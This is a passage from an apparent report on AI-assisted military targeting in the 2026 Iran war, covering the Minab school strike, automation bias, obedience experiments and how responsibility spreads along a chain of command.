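To let only six errors through at 1,200 nominations, the reviewers would have to catch 114 of the 120, or 95%, in a tenth of the time. Alternatively, the program's error rate could fall from 10% to 1%. Hiring 27 more reviewers would restore the 18 minutes, though 60 errors would still pass unless the extra time helped reviewers catch more. The reviewers can't make any of these changes, but their superiors can at least decide how many reviewers to put on the shift and how many nominations to accept.

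The captain at the end of the chain is in a much better position. If the reviewers never reject a good target, 1,140 of the 1,200 nominations go forward, and 60 of them, about one in nineteen, are wrong. The review has almost halved the risk that any one order is mistaken. Like the commander who approves forty strikes, whoever approves the whole list has a weaker excuse, because 60 of the strikes on it will hit the wrong thing.

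### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

American forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, acknowledged in a video that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through data in seconds (Common Dreams, *Did US Military Rely on AI Targeting for Bombing of Iranian School?*, 2026). Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

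The role of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is less certain. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude works inside Maven, where it ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said in an interview that he did not know whether or how the company's software had helped select targets in Iran.

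The pace is better documented. Lyngaas reports that General Michael Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor, told an audience that Centcom had built a system that could handle over a thousand targets every 24 hours. The United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days. Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, an opinion piece that argues for binding rules, that this is more than in the first six months of the bombing campaign against ISIS.

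These figures do not show how long anyone spent checking a target. The size of the targeting staff is not public, and some of the files were years old, so a thousand strikes in a day need not mean a thousand reviews that day. The most specific evidence comes from a Bloomberg investigation carried in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In past conflicts, staff spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, including assessing how each fitted the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

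Bloomberg's sources also said that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm, and that Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. If ten people had divided 1,000 targets over a 12-hour shift, each person would have had about seven minutes per target. One person working alone would have had 43 seconds per target, but the planners did not involve the team at all.

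Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. That may well be true, but a human decision can still be badly informed. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission took up this problem in Congress on 16 September 2026, at its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and an ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports witnesses' warnings that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports.

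The warning is consistent with the arithmetic, but the commission's record includes the +972 article on Lavender, so the hearing should not count as independent confirmation of what happened in Gaza.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reported that they killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Some other counts are higher. It was a Saturday morning and about 260 pupils were at school, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*.

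The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility when Bloomberg published its findings in September. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the Pentagon's inquiry was nearly complete but officials planned to withhold the results until after the midterms. There was no sign of a release by early December. Most of what the public knows about the inquiry therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

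The school stood on land once part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, one of Iran's armed forces. By about 2016, a wall separated the two. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes the school's website and years of online activity. But officers at Centcom used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency to create the coordinates, according to people whom The New York Times (2026) interviewed about the preliminary findings.

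An American analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. A further vetting step might have exposed the mistake, but The Decoder reports that the step is optional and that staff may have skipped it.

Accounts differ on AI's part in the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* bases the claim in its headline on unnamed sources. According to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive part in selecting the target. Officials cited by Bloomberg said some Centcom staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. It is not clear why they expected that. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there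 is no evidence its software was at fault.

These accounts are mostly compatible. People had not updated the label on a building, Maven carried the label forward with the rest of the data, and some of the staff assumed the software had checked it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not show that an AI system independently decided to attack a school.

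A July report is harder to reconcile with this account. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence for the sake of "expediency". The warnings reportedly appeared in the targeting platform itself. If both this report and Bloomberg's are right, some staff may have been relying on the software for warnings that other people had already dismissed.

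The argument from ignorance fits the crew that launched the missiles well. They were far away and probably had little more than coordinates, so they could not have seen the playground. But Tomahawk crews were in the same position in 1991, long before Maven, so software did not cause the crew's ignorance.

It works badly for the targeting staff as a group. Anyone with a commercial satellite image or a search engine could have found the school. United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. They also concluded that the failure went beyond negligence and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

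Individual reviewers may have a better defence than the group. A reviewer who opened a file describing a Revolutionary Guard facility, with nothing to suggest otherwise, had little specific reason to doubt it. Gary Corn, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. That depends partly on whether the reviewer could see the file's age, since a decade without updates is a reason to look again even if nothing in the file hints at a school.

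Anyone who deliberately bypassed the warnings has no such defence. They may not have known that the building was a school, but they knew that the evidence needed checking and that they were not going to check it. That is close to the knowing wrong that Rosen requires, although they might have sincerely believed that the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented.

### Whoever set the pace

Many people would say that whoever imposed the hurry is to blame for a rushed review, and the record from Minab gives that view a good deal of support. In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and officials told Bloomberg that this left less time to finalise targets. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a military which deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack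 of time to excuse skipped precautions. Otherwise an army could avoid its duty to verify by hurrying.

This reasoning depends on who decides the timing. A ship's crew facing an incoming missile has only as much time as the enemy allows. The United States chose when to attack Iran, so it could have spent another week on the target list. The planners wanted to move fast to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. That reason may outweigh another eighteen minutes of checking for a missile battery, but it is much less convincing when applied to every one of a thousand targets.

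Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan: one in 2015 that hit a medical facility and killed at least 42 people, and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. The comparison suggests that the Pentagon had a problem with mistaken strikes before it began using Maven.

Moving the blame up the chain to an institution may leave nobody in particular responsible, though. Officials told Bloomberg that the strike resulted from an accumulation of small decisions, and one told CNN that the failures went back years, according to Egypt Independent. The politician who wanted a big first day, the official who cut the civilian harm teams and the manager who left two databases unconnected can each blame the others. But most of these people had weeks or years to think about what they were doing, so they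 cannot say they were rushed, even if the reviewers can.

Holding superiors responsible also need not excuse the people below them, since blaming one person more does not require blaming another less. A reviewer who had 27 seconds with a file may not know what the building is, but knows they have not really checked. If they mark the target as verified anyway, their ignorance may excuse the mistake about the building but not the false assurance. The captain may fire because of that assurance. Vitoria let ordinary soldiers trust their superiors' deliberation, but that trust is unsafe when a reviewer has falsely marked a target as verified.

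A reviewer who marks a thousand files "not checked" may lose the job to someone more obliging. That risk is a reason to blame a junior reviewer who signs for unchecked files far less than the general who planned the shift, but the signature is still false. Marking the files honestly would also let the commander choose between striking unchecked targets and waiting, a choice that the false signatures conceal.

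### What a screen can show that a folder could not

The software's supporters think it reveals reasons, although this report has so far mostly described it as hiding them. A paper target folder held only what someone had put in it, and a reviewer who wanted more had to telephone someone. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff had previously done this work in eight or nine separate systems and moved detections between them by hand. Kurilla says AI gives people hundreds of thousands of data points in a more coherent form.

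Minab is good evidence for this view as well as against it. Someone had recorded the changes in a 2019 note, and a system that searched both databases could have shown it to the reviewer. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags anything that might disqualify it. An anonymous source familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already caught some anomalies. No other source or figures support that claim, but the idea is sound. The 2015 and 2021 strikes also show that the older ways of working could fail badly.

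Military Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old by the standards of AI and may no longer describe the system. Accuracy in identifying objects also would not have mattered much at Minab, where the building was easy to see but wrongly labeled.

What the screen is designed to show matters more. A reviewer who is shown a rank, a recommended weapon and a finished legal justification sees one side of the case. The same software could put the newest image at the top, with its date, and list the reasons the target might be protected. It could also show how often its past suggestions were wrong, though the military may not keep track of this. According to Hehir, when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said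 it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used.

If the supporters are right about what software can show, the argument from ignorance can no longer rest on the claim that soldiers could not have found out. A reviewer in 1991 could honestly say that the note was in another building, but one who can open it with a click, and has time to read it, has a much weaker excuse. A reviewer with 27 seconds for each file, however, still cannot realistically check the other 149 inputs.

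## Trusting a machine's recommendation and deferring to it too far

A reviewer with eighteen minutes and a complete file may still approve a bad target because the program ranked it highly and the reviewer assumes there must be a good reason. Some Centcom staff reportedly made a similar assumption before the strike on Minab, expecting Maven to catch outdated intelligence. Having the means to judge an order therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will use them. Psychologists have been measuring how far people defer to machines since at least the early 1990s, but they have seldom tested soldiers.

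### Trust, bias, aversion and obedience

Trusting a machine is often sensible, but how much to trust it should depend on how reliable it is for the task. If a program has been right about nine buildings in ten, an officer reviewing the warehouse file should give its ranking a good deal of weight, but less in a town unlike the ones where engineers tested it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, describe two forms, both seen in early flight-simulator studies. People make errors of commission when they act on a wrong output despite contrary evidence. In a small NASA study from 1992, three quarters of the crews with an automatic checklist followed its suggestion to shut down an engine, although their instruments showed that the other engine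 was more badly damaged. Only a quarter of the crews with a paper checklist did the same. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because no alarm has sounded. In a later study led by the psychologist Linda Skitka, people with an automated aid noticed 59% of the problems it failed to announce, while people without one noticed 97%. Omission is the main danger for a captain "on the loop", who has to spot a mistake before the weapon arrives.

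Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, is rejecting a machine's good advice in favour of one's own worse judgement. It can kill civilians too, because an officer who routinely disregards the program's advice will also ignore it when it correctly marks a building as a school.

Obedience differs from all of these because it doesn't require believing the machine is right. A person can think a robot's instruction is pointless or cruel and still carry it out. People may also treat a machine's ranking as something they must obey, even though it has no authority over them.

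An officer who approves a warehouse as a target after a machine ranks it highly could be showing reasonable trust, automation bias or obedience, and a single approval isn't enough to tell which. Researchers therefore vary whether the advice is right and observe what people do.

### Why a weaker judge is worth having

When a system is better than the officers who check it, Raz's test counts against overriding it, but it doesn't follow that the officers should stop forming their own view.

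Suppose a system and an officer each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a building is a weapons store. The system is right 90% of the time, the officer is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 26% of cases (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8). The system is wrong in 31% of those disagreements (0.08 / 0.26). So if someone has to choose between the two answers on the spot, the system's is more likely to be right.

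But a decision about a warehouse can wait, so the staff can look again when the officer and the system disagree. In a hundred cases, the system makes ten errors and the officer flags eight. If the staff always find the truth on the second look, only two errors remain.

Now suppose that the officer sees the system's answer first and, whenever they would have disagreed, copies it three quarters of the time.

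| Per 100 cases | Officer judges independently | Officer sees the answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 26 | 6.5 |
| System errors that the officer flags | 8 | 2 |
| System errors that the officer endorses | 2 | 8 |
| Chance of error when both agree | 2.7% | 8.6% |

Copying the system's answers makes the officer right more often, because most of those answers are correct, but it removes most of the value of the officer's check. When the officer agrees with the system, the chance of error now falls from 10% to only 8.6%, where it used to fall to under 3%, and the commander may not know this has changed. An officer who records a judgement before seeing the system's answer would avoid this problem.

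The independent check spends time on false alarms, which make up 18 of the 26 disagreements. A second look at all 26, at eighteen minutes each, takes nearly eight hours. That is little time for reviewing a hundred buildings, but incoming missiles leave no time for such checks.

The calculation also depends on the officer's and the program's errors being independent. If both rely on the database that listed the Minab school as a military site, they will make the same mistake. In that case, a mediocre officer with a new photograph of the site is more useful than an excellent officer with only the old file.

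Making the system more accurate may further weaken the officer's check on it. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with aids that are constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies. If a system is wrong once in a hundred cases and the officer catches only a fifth of its errors, 0.8 errors get through per hundred cases, compared with two for the 90% system with an alert officer. The army would still be better off with the more accurate system, but the officer would not be much of a safeguard.

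### Simulated decisions to kill

The figure of three quarters is invented, but experiments have found people changing their answers at rates not far below it. For *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues ran a simulated drone mission with 135 undergraduates and then with 423 online volunteers. To make participants take it seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. Participants then saw eight aerial pictures for about two thirds of a second each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. One picture returned without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

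When the robot disagreed, the undergraduates reversed their answer 58.3% of the time and the volunteers 67.3%. The undergraduates' first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. The volunteers' accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance. Giving the robot a human face and manner made little difference. People changed their minds in 65.1% of cases even with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

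Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and the robot had warned everyone that it could make mistakes. But the participants never learned whether an answer had been right, and on average they rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100. They also had little chance of detecting that the robot was useless. Someone who is right 72% of the time would disagree with a robot that is right 90% of the time in about four rounds out of twelve. These participants disagreed with the robot in six, a difference that would be hard to notice. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people trust an unknown machine a lot when they are unsure of themselves, but weaker evidence that they would ignore a clear warning in front of them.

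Participants who thought the robot more intelligent reversed their answers more often, which suggests that they believed it and were not just doing as it said. Participants were also less willing to change an answer from "civilians" to "enemies" than the other way round, so bad advice to shoot had somewhat less effect than bad advice to hold fire.

### Cadets and civilians

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports an earlier survey experiment with far more participants. The 9,000 adults, from nine countries, had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a suggestion, sometimes wrong, from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" described as either well tested or still in training.

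People with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after receiving its advice. The rate rose to 25% for those with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI and more knowledge corrects this. That may be so, but some of the advice was correct, so switching wasn't always an error. These rates measure how readily people changed their answers, which is only part of automation bias. Only 25 respondents answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly. The survey also dates from 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, and attitudes have probably changed a great deal since then.

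Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the matter, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials and civilians in 9.0%, including trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8% and 18%. The cadets' trust was also roughly reasonable in that they switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, and whether the adviser was human made almost no difference.

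It is less certain that military education caused the difference. The cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after an adjustment for practice scores, but the groups also answered three years apart. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training was the cause.

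The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that aversion is far more common than bias. This figure is probably too high. According to the paper, the analysis counts only trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets each completed five easy rounds, and AI advice was given in 44% of those rounds. That makes about 519 trials, almost exactly the 516 in the analysis. So the count seems to include cadets who were right the first time, received advice that agreed with them and kept their answer.

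### When the advice is about right and wrong

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell and colleagues (2025) tested advice on a moral question rather than a factual one like identifying an aircraft. The participants were 62 US military cadets who had spent three months working with an adviser in a simulated command centre. For 41 of them the adviser was a talking robot head, and for 21 it was a human. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives, with five options running from one extreme to the other.

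After the cadets had chosen, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant accepting more civilian deaths. Thirty cadets changed their answer: 20 of the 41 with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human one. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, though more soldiers would die, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their first choice.

The robot seems to have influenced the cadets as much as the human did, but the groups were so small that a real gap of twenty percentage points could easily go unnoticed. Every group also received advice, so nobody knows how many cadets would have changed their minds simply because they were asked again.

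A cadet who changes an answer also isn't necessarily deferring to the adviser. "Minimise total deaths" is a reason as well as a recommendation, and a cadet can assess it without knowing how the robot works. Few cadets said they changed their answer because they were following the adviser, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Even so, 28 people changed their answer and then changed it back on the advice of the same source. The person who decides which consideration a military adviser raises last may therefore have a good deal of influence over who dies.

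### Taking orders from a robot

Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot*, tested obedience more directly with a milder version of Stanley Milgram's electric-shock experiments. Forty people pressed buttons that they falsely believed gave shocks to someone in the next room. Half took instructions from a humanoid robot and half from a professor. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 90% of each group pressed all ten buttons, so only two people in each refused to finish.

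The participants were in a university laboratory and knew that researchers had put the robot there, so they may have been obeying the researchers. If anything, this possibility makes the result more relevant to armies, because a targeting program in a military headquarters also has an institution behind it. But most targeting software gives rankings rather than commands like the robot's, so the result applies mainly to systems that tell a soldier what to do next.

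People don't always obey robots as readily as they obey humans, either. *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* describes a later experiment from the same university, in which 63% of people obeyed a robot that supervised a boring job and 75% obeyed a human. Participants also worked more slowly for the robot.

### What students and volunteers can show about soldiers

Holbrook and colleagues write that their task "bears no resemblance to real-world military threat-detection procedures". Experiments on students and online volunteers can show that a tendency to defer exists and what strengthens it, but not how often a trained officer would defer to a targeting system. The officer knows more about targets and has more to lose from a mistake, which could make deference less likely, but may also be exhausted and under pressure from superiors, which could make it more likely.

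Medicine offers better evidence on how expertise affects deference to a machine. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the product seem credible. When a later one was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a much smaller effect in radiography, where wrong feedback cut students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%.

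Studies of students probably overstate how far professionals defer to a machine, but experienced people do defer. Radiologists can often find out later whether a patient had cancer. Someone who reviews targets may never learn what was in the building, and so may learn less from years on the job about when to doubt the program.

Tiredness may matter as much as experience. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, a study of undersea threat detection, people used automatic cues reasonably sensibly, but the cues did not improve their performance when they were alert. When tired, they became more confident in their false alarms.

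Evidence from serving officers is mostly about what they say. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about imaginary AI systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, their trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. They also trusted AI more when humans kept some control and when international rules governed it. But an officer can draw these distinctions in a classroom and still approve a ranked list without scrutiny at four in the morning, and the survey did not test for that.

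### Petrov and the Patriot crews

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that the system was new and he did not fully trust it, and that ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

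Much of the story comes from Petrov himself, who also said that he had not been sure. But his decision was good even without hindsight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system gave a false alarm one night in a thousand and that the chance of a real attack on any night was one in a hundred thousand. An alarm would be about a hundred times more likely to be false than true. Petrov also knew what an American attack ought to look like, which the satellites could not detect.

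Twenty years later, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in units whose established practice was to default to the automatic settings. The crews could have vetoed the engagements. French and Lindsay, relying on a book by the military analyst Peter Singer, say the crews were unwilling to overrule what they saw as the computer's better judgement.

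The odds should also have made the crews suspicious. Coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties in that war, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. But the crew that shot down the Tornado was in a harder position than Petrov. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, so the crew thought it was coming for them. The British inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide, and that Patriot crews trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Petrov had to report what he believed, and other people would have decided whether to launch.

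Soldiers can also err by trusting a machine too little. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. French and Lindsay present this as automation bias, saying that the ship's Aegis system misidentified the plane as a fighter and nobody in the command crew disagreed. Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis identified the plane correctly and the crew rejected its identification. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's equipment had correctly recorded the plane climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending. This finding fits the second account better, so more trust in the machine might have saved the passengers.

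The Patriot case also gives reason to doubt the word "bias", because a crew that trusts the system as it was trained to do is following instructions. Kahn and colleagues argue that if procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior decisions, not the operator's psychology. They take a similar view of Lavender, and think that the early reports of officers having only seconds to review each target were probably wrong and that the army's use of the program reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. The officers who spoke to +972 gave a different account of the review times, but not of where the policy came from. On either account, teaching those officers about automation bias would not have changed the policy they were following.

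## Feeling responsible, and keeping the skill of moral judgement

Officers who approve targets at the pace their army sets may come to feel that the strikes are somebody else's doing. The feeling doesn't excuse them, but it may affect whether they stop to weigh an order. Psychologists have studied this feeling for decades in human chains of command, and a few now study chains that include machines. Some philosophers also worry that soldiers who leave hard decisions to software will gradually lose the ability to make them.

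### Three meanings of "responsible"

A person is morally responsible for a harm, as the term is used here, if they deserve blame for it. Devitt (2022), who writes on military AI at the University of Queensland, gives the conditions for this. The person must have caused the harm or contributed significantly to it, and must have been at fault through intent, recklessness or negligence. They must also have understood the situation, been able to intervene and been free to decide.

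Being held responsible means having to answer for a harm, whether or not you deserve blame. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew's negligence causes a collision. The Navy relieves her of command anyway, because responsibility comes with the command.

People can feel more or less responsible than they are. A captain who bombed a grain store in good faith may feel guilty for years, while the reviewer who marked the file as checked without reading it feels nothing. Experiments on orders and machines mostly measure how responsible people feel, and that feeling may fall by half in a soldier who is still as responsible as before.

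### The person in the middle

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram had volunteers punish a man's mistakes in a memory test with increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake and the man was an actor. In the standard version, 25 of 40 people continued to the maximum of 450 volts, although they could hear him scream. In another version, the volunteer only read out the test words, while someone working for Milgram posed as a second volunteer and gave the shocks. This time 37 of 40 continued to the end.

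*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 people in all, and concluded that this kind of indirectness was one of eight factors that affected obedience. But the person reading the words also had companions who went along with the experiment. In another version, companions urged the volunteer to obey but the volunteer still gave the shocks, and 29 of 40 finished, so company may explain part of the rise from 25 to 37. Archival researchers have also found discrepancies between Milgram's published account and what he did. But the psychologists Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann reported a similar pattern in 1974, when people who passed on an order to give shocks obeyed more often than people who had to carry it out.

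Contact with the victim had the opposite effect. Only 12 of 40 volunteers in Milgram's experiment finished when they had to hold the victim's hand against a metal plate, and only 3 of 20 when the victim was a friend or relative. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, expected people to obey less if they had first taught the learner than if they had only checked his answers. Their results partly confirmed this. Of the 40 people who only checked answers, 36 pressed all ten switches.

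The staff officers who forward the warehouse file are in much the same position as the volunteer who read out the words. They are necessary to the strike and could delay it, but someone else will fire. If these experiments apply to armies, staff officers will find it easier to go along with a bad strike than the captain will. That is unfortunate if, as Vitoria thought, advisers have the heavier duty to examine what they help bring about.

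### What people feel when they follow orders

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing an action and its results. Researchers can ask people how responsible they feel, but people may give the answer they think they should, so many researchers also use an indirect measure. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the time between the two. People tend to judge this time to be shorter when they acted voluntarily than when something else moved their finger, so researchers take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

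For *Only giving orders?* (2018), Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard recruited 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The shocks were real and painful, and each one earned the person who chose it five euro cents. Agents later rated their responsibility at 89% when they had chosen freely whether to give a shock, and at 41% when they had followed a commander's orders. Under orders, their average estimate of the delay between their key press and a tone also rose from 437 to 487 milliseconds, which researchers treat as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

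The commanders said they felt highly responsible (81.5%), but their time estimates were almost the same when they gave the orders (477 milliseconds) as when they only watched the agent choose (475 milliseconds). By this indirect measure, the agency that the subordinate lost did not pass to the commander. This is troubling for anyone who hopes that responsibility simply moves up the chain, but a difference of a few hundredths of a second is weak evidence for a moral conclusion. The commanders also spoke their orders without pressing anything, which may have weakened their sense of agency regardless of rank.

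*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) added a person in the middle. In the second of its two studies, 48 people sent orders to somebody else, who gave the shocks. They rated their responsibility at 76% when they chose the orders themselves and 56% when they only passed on the experimenter's orders. The time estimates did not differ. Thirteen of the 48 said they had deliberately disobeyed on some trials, ten of them by sparing the victim, so refusal was still possible from the middle position.

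People who felt more responsible also ordered fewer shocks when they were free to choose. The correlation was −0.39, so the ratings account for about 15% of the variation in the number of shocks. Making soldiers feel responsible may therefore make them more careful, but the influence could also run the other way, since people who want the money have a motive to tell themselves that the shocks are not their fault.

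### Cadets, privates and officers

These volunteers were civilians, but armies train people to take orders. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar experiment with 38 first-year officer cadets in Belgium and 39 civilian students. The students' time estimates showed a weaker sense of agency under orders than when they chose freely. The cadets' sense of agency was already low when they chose freely, so their estimates hardly differed between the two conditions. It made no difference whether an officer in uniform or a civilian scientist gave the orders.

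A second study compared privates, junior cadets, and senior cadets with about five years of officer training. Privates and junior cadets again showed little difference between choosing and obeying, but senior cadets did show a difference, much as the students had. The researchers suggest that years of following orders make free choice feel like obedience, and that training officers to answer for their decisions reverses this.

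The study offers some support for that account. Junior cadets who stayed in the army had a lower sense of agency than those who left, so dropout probably doesn't fully explain the senior cadets' stronger sense of agency. But the researchers compared different people rather than following the same people through training. The senior cadets also had master's degrees, while privates needed only an elementary school certificate. And when free to choose, the senior cadets differed clearly from the privates but not from the junior cadets, and the comparison with junior cadets matters most for a claim about the effects of officer training.

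A low sense of agency might matter most when a soldier refuses an order. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* compared civilians and officer cadets and found that the cadets had a lower sense of agency when they disobeyed, even when they did so to spare somebody. The paper suggests that cadets who refuse an order may not feel the refusal is fully their own, which is surprising if one thinks of refusal as an act of conscience.

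### Machines that obey and machines that advise

In Caspar and colleagues' 2022 experiments, people also gave orders to a simple machine that pressed the button they chose. In the first study, 40 people rated their responsibility almost the same whether a machine or a human carried out their orders (82% and 81%). In the second, the rating was higher with the machine (86%) than with a human (76%), perhaps because a machine like this can't share the blame as another person can.

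So a commander who launches a weapon might feel more responsible than one who orders a soldier to fire. But Caspar and colleagues found that although people felt ten points more responsible with the machine, they ordered about as many shocks, an average of 22.6 out of 60 compared with 22.5 with the human. The device also only carried out orders, whereas a drone that chooses its own targets makes part of the decision, and its commander may feel differently about the result.

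Software that advises seems to have the opposite effect on feelings. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prevel and colleagues (2023) asked 31 Belgian cadets to act as drone operators. A grid on a screen showed the positions of allied troops and sometimes an enemy. If the cadets held fire, the enemy would kill five allies. If they attacked, they would kill the enemy, but in the hard cases they also had a 10% to 50% chance of killing between 10 and 30 allies.

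The cadets worked with three levels of help. At the lowest, the screen only marked the area at risk. At the next, it also showed a scale of expected losses. At the highest, a program recommended attacking or holding fire, whichever would lead to fewer allied deaths on average. For example, it recommended attacking when there was a 20% chance of killing 20 allies, an expected loss of four, but holding fire when the chance was 40%, an expected loss of eight.

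The cadets felt a good deal less responsible when they had more help, but their decisions changed little. After each round, they rated their responsibility for their decisions from −100 to 100. The average fell from 84 with the least help to 72 with the scale and 59 with the recommendation. This is a large effect (a partial eta squared of 0.36), as the level of help explained about a third of the variation left after allowing for differences between cadets. The help had no detectable effect on their time estimates or on the proportion of trials on which they attacked. They made the choice with the lowest expected losses 94.1% of the time with the least help and 95.8% with the recommendation, a difference that could be due to chance.

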